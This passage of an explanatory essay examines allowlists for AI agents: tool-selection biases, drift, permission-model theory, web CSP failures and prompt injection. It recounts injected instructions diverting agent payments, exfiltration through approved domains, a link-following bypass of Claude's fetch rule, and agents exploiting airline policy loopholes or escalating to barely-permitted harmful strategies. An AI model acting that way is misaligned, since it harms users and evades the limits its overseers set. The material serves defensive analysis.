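In these tests, the agent's choice did no harm because the two copies worked identically. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested what happens when the advertised tool is worse. The main experiments used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, with hypotheses fixed in advance. Between equally capable tools, adding four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as adding a verifiable specification did.

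Praise also drew the models toward some tools that couldn't do the job. When a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, nano chose that tool 16% of the time when it wasn't praised and 51% when it was. Mini chose it 0% and 21% of the time. In the worst case, the task involved a 300-megabyte file, and one tool was limited to 5 megabytes and the other to 2 gigabytes. Nano picked the 5-megabyte tool half the time even without praise, and 80% of the time with praise. But neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however strongly it was praised. The models apparently ruled out obvious mismatches, but praise could outweigh a limit that took some arithmetic to check.

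Changing how the list presented the tools helped more than warning the agent. When Wang put the limits in separate fields and removed the sales text, nano's correct choices rose from 49% to 88%. In an earlier exploratory experiment, a warning that some tools belonged to commercial partners affected only one of five models.

Agents also respond to details that nobody wrote as advertising. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) examined tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and found 169 tools named "send_email" with 78 different sets of input fields. In August and September 2026, the researchers tested five models on pairs of tools that were identical except for the name of the recipient field. Changing the name from "to" to "recipient_id" cut a tool's share of selections to between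 1% and 10%, while changing it to "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%.

The models may have taken "recipient_id" to mean an account number rather than an email address, which would be a sensible reason to avoid it. When a request asked for a copy to go to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool. So the models do check whether a tool fits, and small cues decide the choice mostly when several tools fit, as they do on an allowlist with many near-duplicates. Li and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could, and the other tests used small or older models, so the strongest current agents may be harder to sway.

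### Position, badges and speed

Shopping agents show similar habits. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online store that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and randomized their positions, prices, ratings and badges. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favored the top row but differed in which columns they favored. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its chance of being chosen about fivefold, from 4.5%. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

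An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Allouah and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite one product's description, using competitors' sales figures but inventing no features. The rewrite made no significant difference in three quarters of cases, but in the rest it could have a large effect, raising one phone case's share by 24 percentage points. A seller can try many rewrites and keep the best one, so the cases where the rewrite worked may be a better guide to a competitive market than the average.

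Measuring only how often a sales phrase wins can hide its strength. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) showed models two matched products, added a phrase to one and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. Six of the phrases and framings tested won at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the extra amount a seller could charge before losing that advantage ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. Some of this effect may be reasonable, since a true statement that 10,000 customers chose a product is evidence about it, but the models couldn't check whether the statement was true.

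A vendor's response speed can matter more than any wording it uses. Microsoft researchers built a simulated market in which AI agents ordered meals or hired contractors from businesses that other agents represented. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports that buyers accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. Being first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so it could gain more by answering faster than by improving its offer.

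A longer list of businesses made the buyers' results worse. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses either way. Bansal and colleagues suspect that with more results, an agent was more likely to contact a poorly matched business and then accept its early offer.

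The experiment also tested fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions in business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these, but hidden instructions often diverted every payment made by weaker models. The businesses in this market did not learn from their results. The experiment therefore measured how much a seller could gain by exploiting the buyers' habits, but not how quickly real sellers would do so or how far buyers would adapt in response.

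### What sellers do once they are chosen

Even a buyer who can't be swayed by wording may overlook a seller's incentives. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market for expert services, such as car repair, in which only the seller knows what the customer needs. GPT-5.1 acted as both customer and seller. Each customer had an equal chance of a small or a big problem, and solving either was worth 10. A small repair cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while a big repair cost 6 and fixed both.

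Suppose customers can see which repair they got and pay the listed price for it. One seller charges 3 for the small repair and 7 for the big one, so it earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. Its customers gain 5 on average. A rival charges 3 and 6, so a buyer who compares prices picks the rival. But the rival earns 1 on the small repair and nothing on the big one, so if it is selfish, it always does the small one. Half its customers pay 3 and still have their problem, and the average gain is 2 instead of 5.

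The AI buyers made this kind of mistake by looking at how low the prices were and not at what the markups implied. Over 16 rounds, they didn't push sellers toward honesty. A liability rule requiring sellers to fix the problem brought every customer into the market. Setting conditions on what approved sellers must deliver can therefore protect buyers who choose badly, although sellers could still overcharge under this rule.

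### When an approved item changes

Approval applies to an item as it was when somebody checked it. Afterward, the company may get a new owner, the software a new version and the product a new price, while the name on the list stays the same. This gradual change from what was approved is called drift.

Searching for the best option makes drift more dangerous. Suppose a list has 100 tools, and each independently has a 2% chance per year of becoming harmful. After a year, a tool picked at random has a 2% chance of being harmful, but there is an 87% chance that the list contains at least one harmful tool. If the change that made it harmful also raises its score, a maximizer will choose it. That could easily happen if a new owner cuts the price and makes up the difference by selling customers' data.

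Re-approval means checking listed items again, either on a schedule or after a known change. Italy's certificates for public-works bidders last five years, with a reassessment every three. In the example with 100 tools, the list would almost certainly include at least one harmful tool after three years without a check. Even if monthly checks removed every harmful tool, the chance of having one on the list would still reach about 15% by the end of each month. Re-approval also misses any problem the original check couldn't detect, and a vendor who knows the date of the next check can behave well until it has passed.

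Version pinning prevents one kind of drift by fixing the exact version of a tool that an agent may use. The system can compare the current file's digital fingerprint with the approved file's and refuse to run the tool if they differ. The fingerprint should also cover the tool's description and input fields, because the experiments on tool choice show that editing these can multiply how often a tool is used, even if its code stays the same.

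Pinning does less for a tool that runs on the vendor's own servers, because the vendor can change what happens there while the pinned file on the customer's machine stays identical. Pinning also doesn't prevent changes to the price, the owner or the data that the tool returns. A contract can limit price increases or require notice of a sale, but somebody still has to enforce it. A pinned version also keeps its security holes until somebody approves the repaired one, so pinning without regular re-approval replaces the risk of a harmful update with the risk of an unpatched hole.

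The model that makes the choice can also change. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model went from favoring the bottom row of products to favoring the top one. Sales shifted substantially between products that had not changed. A buyer can also pin the model version for as long as the provider offers it, but this preserves the old model's mistakes. GPT-4o missed the cheapest of several otherwise identical products more than 25% of the time when it was only 1% cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed about 9% of the time when the difference was small.

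A tool's role can change even if the tool and the model choosing it stay the same. Suppose an office approves an expensive translation service as a backup, expecting to use it for a few documents a year, and checks it accordingly. If the main service's price then doubles, the backup may become the cheapest option and receive every document, including confidential ones. If the office rechecks only items that have changed, it would recheck the main service but not the backup.

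## Can a list of harmless actions permit a harmful plan?

The backup translation service became risky because of a price change elsewhere on the list. Even when nothing changes, an approved item's risk can depend on what else the list permits. The airline agent, for example, took two permitted steps, upgrading a ticket and then changing the flights, to reach a result the policy was meant to prevent.

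### Ten actions, twenty steps

Suppose an office assistant program may perform ten actions, such as reading a file, searching the web and sending a message, and takes twenty steps to finish a task. With ten choices at each step, the list permits 10²⁰ sequences. The person who wrote the list probably pictured only a handful of them. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all.

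Each item also covers many actions, because it takes arguments. If "send a message" lets the program choose among 50 recipients and 1,000 attachments, it covers 50,000 actions, even without counting differences in the message's text. With 100 versions of each of the ten actions, the number of twenty-step sequences rises to 10⁶⁰.

An author who reviews the ten actions one at a time can approve all of them for good reasons and still permit a harmful plan. The assistant needs to read private files and send messages to do its work. Sending the private files to a stranger is unacceptable, but the assistant can do it by taking one approved action after the other. The harm depends on what passes from the first step to the second, so the author can't see it by reviewing either step alone.

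Forbidding the assistant from sending a message at any point after reading a file could block many harmless sequences. If the assistant picked its actions at random, about 61% of twenty-step sequences would break this rule, though most of the messages might have nothing to do with the file.

Designers of networks for classified data have a similar problem. Suppose one computer is trusted to keep top secret data apart from secret data, and another to keep secret data apart from confidential data. Each is strong enough to guard a gap of one level. Once somebody connects them, an intruder who defeats both can move top secret data down two levels, though neither computer is strong enough to guard a gap that wide. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives an algorithm that finds such paths. With *C* computers, *L* links and *D* ranked classes of data, its running time grows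 in proportion to *CD*² + *LD*, which is 2,800 for 100 computers, 300 links and four classes. Checking the whole network therefore takes little computation, but that isn't true of every system of permissions.

### Why no general test for leaks exists

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a computer could work out in advance everything that a set of permitted operations might lead to. Their model is a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, then lets Joe run one and read the other:

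| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Users change the table through a fixed list of commands. A command first tests whether certain rights are present, then carries out a few basic operations. The six basic operations are add a right, delete a right, create a subject, destroy a subject, create an object, and destroy an object. A typical command lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. Commands contain no loops or arithmetic, so each one is easy to understand.

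The system "leaks" a right if some sequence of commands can add that right to a cell that didn't have it. A leak isn't necessarily bad, since Sam may want Joe to read the file. To find out whether Joe could pass the right on, Sam would remove himself and everyone else he trusts from the table, then check whether the remaining subjects could spread it further.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every list of commands and every starting table. Their proof uses Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, in which a head moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite set of rules. The access matrix can imitate any such machine:

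- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject where the head is.
- Each rule of the machine becomes a command that checks for the old state and symbol, deletes them and adds the new ones. If the head runs off the end of the used tape, a command creates another subject.

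At most one command applies at any moment, so the table's changes match the machine's steps exactly. One of the rights stands for the machine's final state, and the system leaks that right if and only if the machine eventually reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict for every machine whether this will happen, so no algorithm can detect every leak.

The question remains undecidable even for systems that can add rights and objects but never delete them, according to *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a set of lecture notes from Purdue University.

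The theorem rules out a single test for all systems, but somebody may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compared this to the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, yet people have written useful grammars and proved them unambiguous. They also found a class of systems that an algorithm can check, in which each command performs only one basic operation. But such a command can't both create a file and record who owns it, and they called these systems "not terribly realistic". (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in the paper, one of them in a proof about this class. The main theorem stands.)

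If commands can't create anything, the table has a fixed size, so an algorithm can in principle explore every state it could reach. However, Harrison and colleagues showed that this problem is among the hardest that a computer with a reasonable amount of memory can solve, and it probably takes exponential time. Similarly, the office assistant's plans could all be checked in theory, but there are 10²⁰ of them, which is too many to check in practice.

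### Four rules that a computer can check quickly

The theorem prompted other researchers to look for a smaller set of operations that they could analyze. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that apparently simple protection mechanisms "may potentially interact in extremely complex ways", and that informal arguments for their safety often overlook something. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, describes the system that came out of this work. It draws users and files as points and rights as arrows between them. Two of the rights are special: "take" and "grant". Users can change the picture in only four ways:

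- If Ann has the take right over Bob, she can copy any right that Bob has.
- If Ann has the grant right over Bob, she can give him any right that she has.
- Ann can create a new user or object and give herself any rights over it.
- Ann can give up rights that she has.

When every point that can pass on rights is a user, Ann can obtain a right over a file exactly when somebody already has that right and a chain of take and grant arrows connects Ann to that person. The direction of the arrows makes no difference. Suppose Carl can read a file, and Ann's only right over Carl is to grant him things. Ann can still obtain the right to read the file. She creates an empty folder with take and grant rights over it, then grants Carl the right to grant things to the folder. Carl grants the folder his right to read the file, and Ann takes that right from the folder.

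If the picture also includes passive objects that can hold rights, the conditions are more complicated, but a computer can still check them in time proportional to the number of points and arrows. For a company with 1,000 users and files in total and 5,000 arrows, the time is proportional to the combined count of 6,000, even though the users could carry out an unlimited number of sequences of actions.

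This test assumes that everyone cooperates, as Carl did. Snyder also analyzed theft, in which nobody who starts with a right ever grants it to anyone. Theft is possible if the thief can obtain the take right over somebody who has the target right. The owner may still be tricked into helping with some other step. Snyder's method also finds the smallest number of users who must act for a right to spread, so a company could tolerate a leak that needs six conspirators but close one that needs only two.

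The take-grant model is easy to check because its four rules are fixed. In the general model, an author can write any commands that fit the format, including ones that require several rights at once, and this freedom lets the commands imitate a computer. Allowlist authors face the same trade-off. If they keep the list simple, one test can cover every sequence of actions, but a list that can express every exception they might want may be impossible to check.

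Even a perfect test for leaked rights would miss the plan to send private files to a stranger. The assistant already has the right to read the files and send messages, and the stranger receives a copy of the contents without gaining any rights over the files. Researchers later extended the take-grant model with rules for information flow, which is closer to what an office would need to check.

### Approved websites that contained too much

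Web developers tested allowlists in practice, on a large scale, long before AI agents existed. Most web pages run small programs called scripts, many of which come from other sites. If an attacker inserts text into a page, a visitor's browser may run it as a script, with access to whatever the visitor can see there. A Content Security Policy limits the damage by restricting which scripts the browser may run, traditionally to those from a list of approved sites.

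Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, searched a Google index of about 106 billion pages and found 26,011 distinct Content Security Policies (CSPs). An attacker who could insert text into a page could easily get around 94.72% of them. The figure was almost the same (94.68%) for the 22,425 policies left after excluding trials and those not meant to limit scripts.

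The most common flaw, found in 87.63% of the policies that tried to limit scripts, was a setting that let the browser run any script written directly into the page, which defeats the purpose of the policy. This was a mistake in the list itself, and site owners often left it in place because removing it would have meant rewriting much of the site.

The next most common flaw, present in 79.17% of the same policies, was approving a site without knowing that it hosted something that could help an attacker run scripts. Of the 15 most frequently approved sites, 14 hosted something of this kind, though in two cases it helped an attacker only if the policy also had another common setting. These were ordinary features that were harmless until another site put their host on its list, so the hosts' owners had no reason to remove them.

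Weichselbaum and colleagues also looked at 2,437 strict policies that avoided the most obvious mistakes. They could still get around 51.05% of these, mostly because of unsafe approved sites. Very short lists were fairly safe, but the median policy named 12 sites, and at that length 94.8% had a usable gap. If each site had an independent 22% chance of being unsafe, this is about what we would expect for 12 sites, while a list of two would have a gap only 39% of the time. (The real chances aren't independent, because the same popular sites appear on many lists.)

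Google's engineers began using such a list for one part of Google Maps in February 2015 and made five major changes to it that year. The list grew to 15 long addresses, and despite this careful maintenance, at least one of them led to an unsafe feature.

These figures are old, and Google's guide for developers, web.dev, now recommends approving individual scripts instead of sites. In one method, the server marks each approved script with a random number, called a nonce, that changes every time the page loads. The browser runs only scripts with the right number, which an attacker can't guess. Another method is to list a digital fingerprint of each approved script. An optional setting lets a trusted script load further scripts without separate approval, which saves work but extends the trust to whatever that script can be made to load.

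*Web Mitigation Metrics*, part of the documentation for Chromium, the software behind Google's Chrome browser, says research has shown lists of hosts to be "mostly ineffective". But many sites have been slow to switch to nonces. Report URI (2026), a company that sells monitoring for these policies, examined 170,057 of them in June 2026 and found nonces in 24.7%. A 2025 survey by HTTP Archive, which tracks how websites are built, found them on about 20% of sites that set rules for scripts. The two samples differ, so the higher 2026 figure isn't evidence of growth.

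### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Adding a sensible permission to a previously safe program can also make harm possible. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and name a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record usage statistics, so it let the compiler write to the folder that held the statistics file. The same folder held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging notes, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

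The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it ran with authority from both Tymshare and the customer and had no way to keep the two apart. Tymshare's permission was meant for writing the statistics and the customer's for writing the notes, but the operating system checked only whether the compiler had permission from either source to write to the file.

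Hardy pointed out that the code for writing debugging notes was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare granted the new permission. To spot the danger in advance, someone would have had to reexamine every case where the compiler wrote a file. Adding an entry to an allowlist can therefore change what the older entries allow. Adding an eleventh entry to a list of ten creates ten new pairs to check, and more than a thousand new combinations in all.

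Tymshare first let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and give the holder permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. A customer without a capability for the billing file would have none to give, and the compiler would use its own only for statistics. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

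AI agents have revived the problem, since they often act for one person while using accounts with much broader permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take, and tells them to verify whom the agent is acting for.

### Rules about combinations of abilities

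An AI agent also makes an unusually gullible deputy, because it may follow instructions that it finds in a web page or an email as if they came from its user. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term, proposed a simple rule about which abilities to keep apart. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three:

- access to private data,
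- exposure to content that an attacker might control,
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

An agent with all three abilities can read an attacker's instructions, collect private data and send it away. Willison therefore advises users never to combine them. The danger grows when people mix tools from different makers, since each maker can secure only its own product. One tool may also supply all three, as when a connector for the code-sharing site GitHub could read public comments, open private projects and publish changes.

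This rule is easy to check. Somebody labels each tool with the abilities it provides, then checks whether the tools together provide all three. Ten tools require 30 yes-or-no answers, however many sequences they allow. Like the take-grant test, the rule covers every sequence at once, but it also forbids many harmless ones.

In October 2025, Meta published *Agents Rule of Two*, a broader version of Willison's rule that also draws on a similar policy from Chromium's developers. It states that an agent should have at most two of three properties in any session: it can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the inbox and sends replies has all three. Meta says an agent that needs all three in a single session should not operate autonomously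 and requires supervision at a minimum.

Willison welcomed the rule but objected, in a comment on his own post *New prompt injection papers* (2025), that it treats the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things as safe. An agent that reads web pages and can delete files could do serious damage without seeing any private data. He added that an exception for this combination would spoil the rule's simplicity.

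The rule can also permit a harmful plan spread over several sessions. The security weblog mbgsec (2025) asked whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. Suppose an agent reads a hostile web page in one session and saves a note to its memory. The next day, in a new session with no web access, it reads the note along with private files and sends an email. If saving a note doesn't count as a change of state and the note counts as trustworthy, each session has only two of the properties. Evoke Security (2025), a company that sells protection for agents, also criticized the rule's logic, though it noted Meta's own warning that the rule isn't a "finish line".

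Human supervision may be a weak substitute for keeping an agent's abilities separate. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers supervised a coding agent, and the researchers replaced one of its permission requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's automatic check would have blocked 89% of such actions.

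Some people think that better models and several layers of defense can make the combination acceptable. The Economist argued in September 2025 that AI engineers should copy Victorian bridge builders, who allowed for unreliable iron by building in extra strength. Willison replied that this approach doesn't suit security, where even 99% protection is "a failing grade" because an attacker will find an attack in the remaining 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

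The best evidence for the optimists is a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running with the automatic check. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate for attacks like these is probably below about 0.4%. But they came from 72 scenarios, and if attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the rate could be as high as 4%. Willison said he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. He also described a kind of attack that he didn't think the check could stop.

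He considers outside communication the easiest ability to remove. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the requests ChatGPT can send to the outside world. Injected instructions can still affect an answer, but they have fewer ways to send data out. The setting also makes ChatGPT less useful, and OpenAI's head of security said it was not meant for everyone.

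A milder approach is to let the agent contact only approved sites, but this has the same weakness as the old web policies. Willison has collected several cases. The default list for Anthropic's Claude Cowork included Anthropic's own service, where an attacker could receive files through their own account. The list for Google's Antigravity included a site that lets anyone record incoming requests. Salesforce still approved a web address whose registration had expired, and security researchers bought it.

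Anthropic's Claude chatbot had a tighter rule. It could open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search or found on a page it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had got around this rule. Each page visit was permitted and revealed almost nothing, but a series of visits gave away a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic responded by removing the chatbot's ability to follow links from pages it had opened.

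## Can a list be written that leaves the strange members out?

Anthropic responded to Paul's attack by removing one of the chatbot's options. People usually repair allowlists this way, waiting for a bad choice and then removing or capping whatever made it possible. Dantzig repaired his list of foods three times, and the next menu still included two pounds of molasses.

### Removing bad options one at a time

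Suppose a list permits 10,000 options, of which 100 are harmful. The harmless ones have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. The harmful ones gain 50 points by cutting corners, so their scores run from 50 to 150, and about 50 of them beat the best harmless option. Whenever a maximizer chooses a harmful option, its owner removes that option from the list. After 49 removals, only about 0.5% of the remaining options are harmful, but the maximizer still chooses a harmful one. After the 50th removal, it chooses a harmless one.

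Removal therefore has to continue until no harmful option outscores the best harmless one. The 50 harmful options still on the list do no damage as long as the scores stay the same. But if a price change lowers every harmless option's score by ten points, about ten of the harmful ones move to the top.

An owner who learns that an option is harmful only when the maximizer chooses it will suffer 50 incidents before finding all 50 harmful options. It is safer to have the program rank its options without acting, then review them from the top down. A reviewer who can recognize harm will find all 50 after 51 reviews, while one who picked options at random would have to examine nearly the whole list.

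Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why the next choice often resembles the one just removed. The search picked the forbidden option for its consequences, and similar options often have the same ones. In the entry's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it finds that it could give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. It switches to cocaine, and when they penalize every prohibited drug, it considers inventing a new one. Further penalties lead it to plan a separate machine that gives people heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run advertisements for the drug. After one more penalty it goes back to helping with the garbage, and all seems well. Then it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and finds that it could alter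 people's brains directly.

In this invented story, each penalty worked for the options the AI could think of at the time, and the problem returned when the AI searched more widely. If every item on an allowlist is fully specified, each removal shortens the list, so the removals must eventually end. But an entry such as "send an email" covers so many options that each stronger optimizer may find new ones that need to be removed.

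Arbital gives three conditions for the pattern. The system searches for whatever meets some criterion, the options are too varied for anyone to describe all the neighbors of a forbidden one, and the score doesn't capture exactly what people want. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because someone who bans the center square can check that no other square works almost the same way. Chess fails the third, because a program can check exactly whether a game is won, so its designers don't have to keep patching its definition of winning.

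Most of the evidence for the pattern is informal. Arbital says that when lawmakers ban a profitable practice, people often switch to a very similar one that is barely legal, though it also says that people are a poor analogy for algorithms. A commenter on a related post cites Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that designed strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, the rules were changed to block its strategy, and it found a similar one that the new rules allowed.

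In a comment on Arbital's entry, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepted most of the argument but doubted that it would matter much. He thought that maximizing a goal while ruling out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", so reasonable people would be unlikely to build advanced systems that way. But milder forms of patching are common. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that designers typically specify a system's reward in several rounds.

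### Learning the rule behind the removals

Someone who has removed four bad options has also given four examples of what they don't want. Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* suggests that a system could learn from them. Armstrong describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When its owner forbids breaking white vases, it breaks a blue one, and when that is forbidden too, it breaks a red one. The robot would do better to generalize from the bans and conclude that it shouldn't break vases.

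In Armstrong's harder example, the bans include vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying orders from a drunk person. He hoped a system could use these to infer quite different rules, such as not imprisoning small children. He left open whether enough examples would make this possible, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

One commenter was optimistic because image-recognition networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. Another replied that the simplest rule can be wrong. If a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits all the evidence and is simpler than any rule about vases. A third objected that the people who patch real systems know them well enough to write broader rules than "no white vases". Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the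 post.

More recent results are mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the airline loopholes once Anthropic stated the purpose of the policy, so a model that understands language can generalize well from an explanation. KataGo trained on many examples of loops, but a retrained attacker soon beat it with new loops. That attacker was searching for situations where KataGo's training failed, while Claude had no incentive to search for gaps in what it had learned. Learning from patches may therefore work better when nothing is searching for such gaps.

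### Drawing the boundary around approved examples

An author can also start from good options and permit only what closely resembles them. Researchers call such a boundary a conservative concept. In an example from Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, someone has a set of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, but 4, 14 and 28 don't. Several rules fit these answers.

| Rule | How many numbers it permits | Permitted number with the most divisors |
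|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | No limit |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 15 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | All tie |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | All tie |

A learner that prefers the simplest rule would choose the first, which also permits −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹. The last rule is useless for finding anything new. The middle two are both fairly simple and fairly narrow, which is the goal Arbital describes.

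The last column shows how a search can defeat a fairly tight rule. Suppose the person was thinking of primes, but the list permits the odd numbers from 3 to 19. Only two of the nine permitted numbers, 9 and 15, are not prime. A random chooser would pick one of them 22% of the time, but an optimizer looking for the number with the most divisors would always pick 15.

In Arbital's main test case, the burrito problem, an AI sees five burritos and five other things, then must make a burrito that is safe to eat. The simplest rule that separates the two groups probably doesn't involve poison. If the owner adds a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a bad example, the AI might still permit one containing ricin. If the owner adds that one too, the AI might permit one containing radioactive iodine. An AI that stays close to the five good burritos avoids all these poisons, even if nobody mentioned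 them, because none of the five contained any. The AI has to compare the burritos themselves, not pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look perfect.

One commenter asked whether such a list was just a classifier tuned to accept very few bad options (false positives). But designers can measure false positives only on labeled examples, which don't include the bad options that nobody has thought of.

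Conservative planning applies the same idea to methods. A conservative planner would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, as people normally do, and not by building tiny machines to assemble it. If an unusual step looks much better than the ordinary ones, the planner can flag it for the user's review. The list then doesn't have to exclude every unusual method in advance, and the planner could still have proposed AlphaGo's move 37.

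Arbital suggests that staying near approved examples might prevent edge instantiation, the tendency of the best solution to lie at an extreme. But it gives a reason to doubt that the boundary would still exclude dangerous options under a strong search. Even a narrow and fairly simple concept might include a few dangerous instances, and a search for the member with some special property could find them.

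An option can be extreme overall even if each of its settings is within the approved range. Suppose each option has 20 independent settings that follow bell curves, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The list's author has approved 100 options, and the list permits any new option whose settings all lie within the ranges seen so far, which extend to about 2.5 on each side of zero. If the score is the sum of the settings, the best permitted option has all 20 at about 2.5, for a total of about 50. The sum has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5, so this option is about 11 standard deviations above average.

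The author could instead limit an option's total distance from the average to that of a typical example, which is also about 4.5. The best permitted option then has every setting at 1, an ordinary value for any single setting. Its score of 20 is still 4.5 standard deviations above average, and only about one random draw in 250,000 would score that high. The limit makes the best option much less extreme, but it is still unlike any example the author approved.

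Tight boundaries also exclude many good options. A new value has a 99/101 chance of falling within the range of 100 earlier ones. An ordinary new option therefore has a (99/101)²⁰ chance, or 67%, of passing on all 20 settings. With only five approved examples, the chance would be (4/6)²⁰, or about one in 3,300.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues considered how a system might learn such a boundary from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If the system builds whatever a classifier rates most confidently as a screwdriver, it may produce an adversarial example. It could instead train against a critic that is trained to distinguish its products from real screwdrivers. But the critic might detect differences the system can't avoid, such as a slightly wrong shade of paint, and reject everything. A third method compares only the most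 important features, but the component that extracts them could have its own adversarial examples. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether "conservative" concepts are a natural category.

### Permitting effects instead of actions

An action that is usually harmless can be destructive in some places, such as moving forward one meter when a vase is in the way. In June 2018, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Worrying about the Vase*, proposed listing the effects an agent may have on objects and penalizing every other effect. He reasoned that nobody can list all the bad things an agent could do. If the list of permitted effects is incomplete, the agent misses some opportunities but should not become dangerous.

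His method, which he called whitelisting, works as follows:

- The agent divides what it sees into objects, and gives each object a probability of belonging to each class. For example, something might be a chair with probability 0.5, a phone with probability 0.3 and a computer with probability 0.2.
- The designer shows the agent examples of acceptable behavior, and it records which changes of class occur in them.
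- After each action, the agent compares its new probabilities with the old ones. It receives a penalty in proportion to how much probability moved from one class to another, unless that change is on the list.

Suppose an object is a vase with probability 0.9 and a pile of shards with probability 0.1. When the agent drives through it, the probabilities swap, so 0.8 of the probability moves from "vase" to "shards". If the designer sets a penalty of ten points per unit of probability moved, the agent loses eight points, so a shortcut that saves two points isn't worth taking.

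The list is directional, so permission to turn shards into a vase does not include permission to break a vase into shards. Permitted changes can also be chained. If the examples show logs becoming planks and planks becoming sawdust, the list permits turning logs into sawdust, even if no example shows that.

Turner also outlined a version without named classes. It represents objects as points in a space where similar objects should lie close together. If an object changes from *z*₁ to *z*₂, the method measures how far this is from the nearest permitted change, using

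min over permitted changes (*a*, *b*) of [ *d*(*z*₁, *a*) + *d*(*z*₂, *b*) ],

where *d* is the distance between two points. This is a conservative boundary drawn around approved effects.

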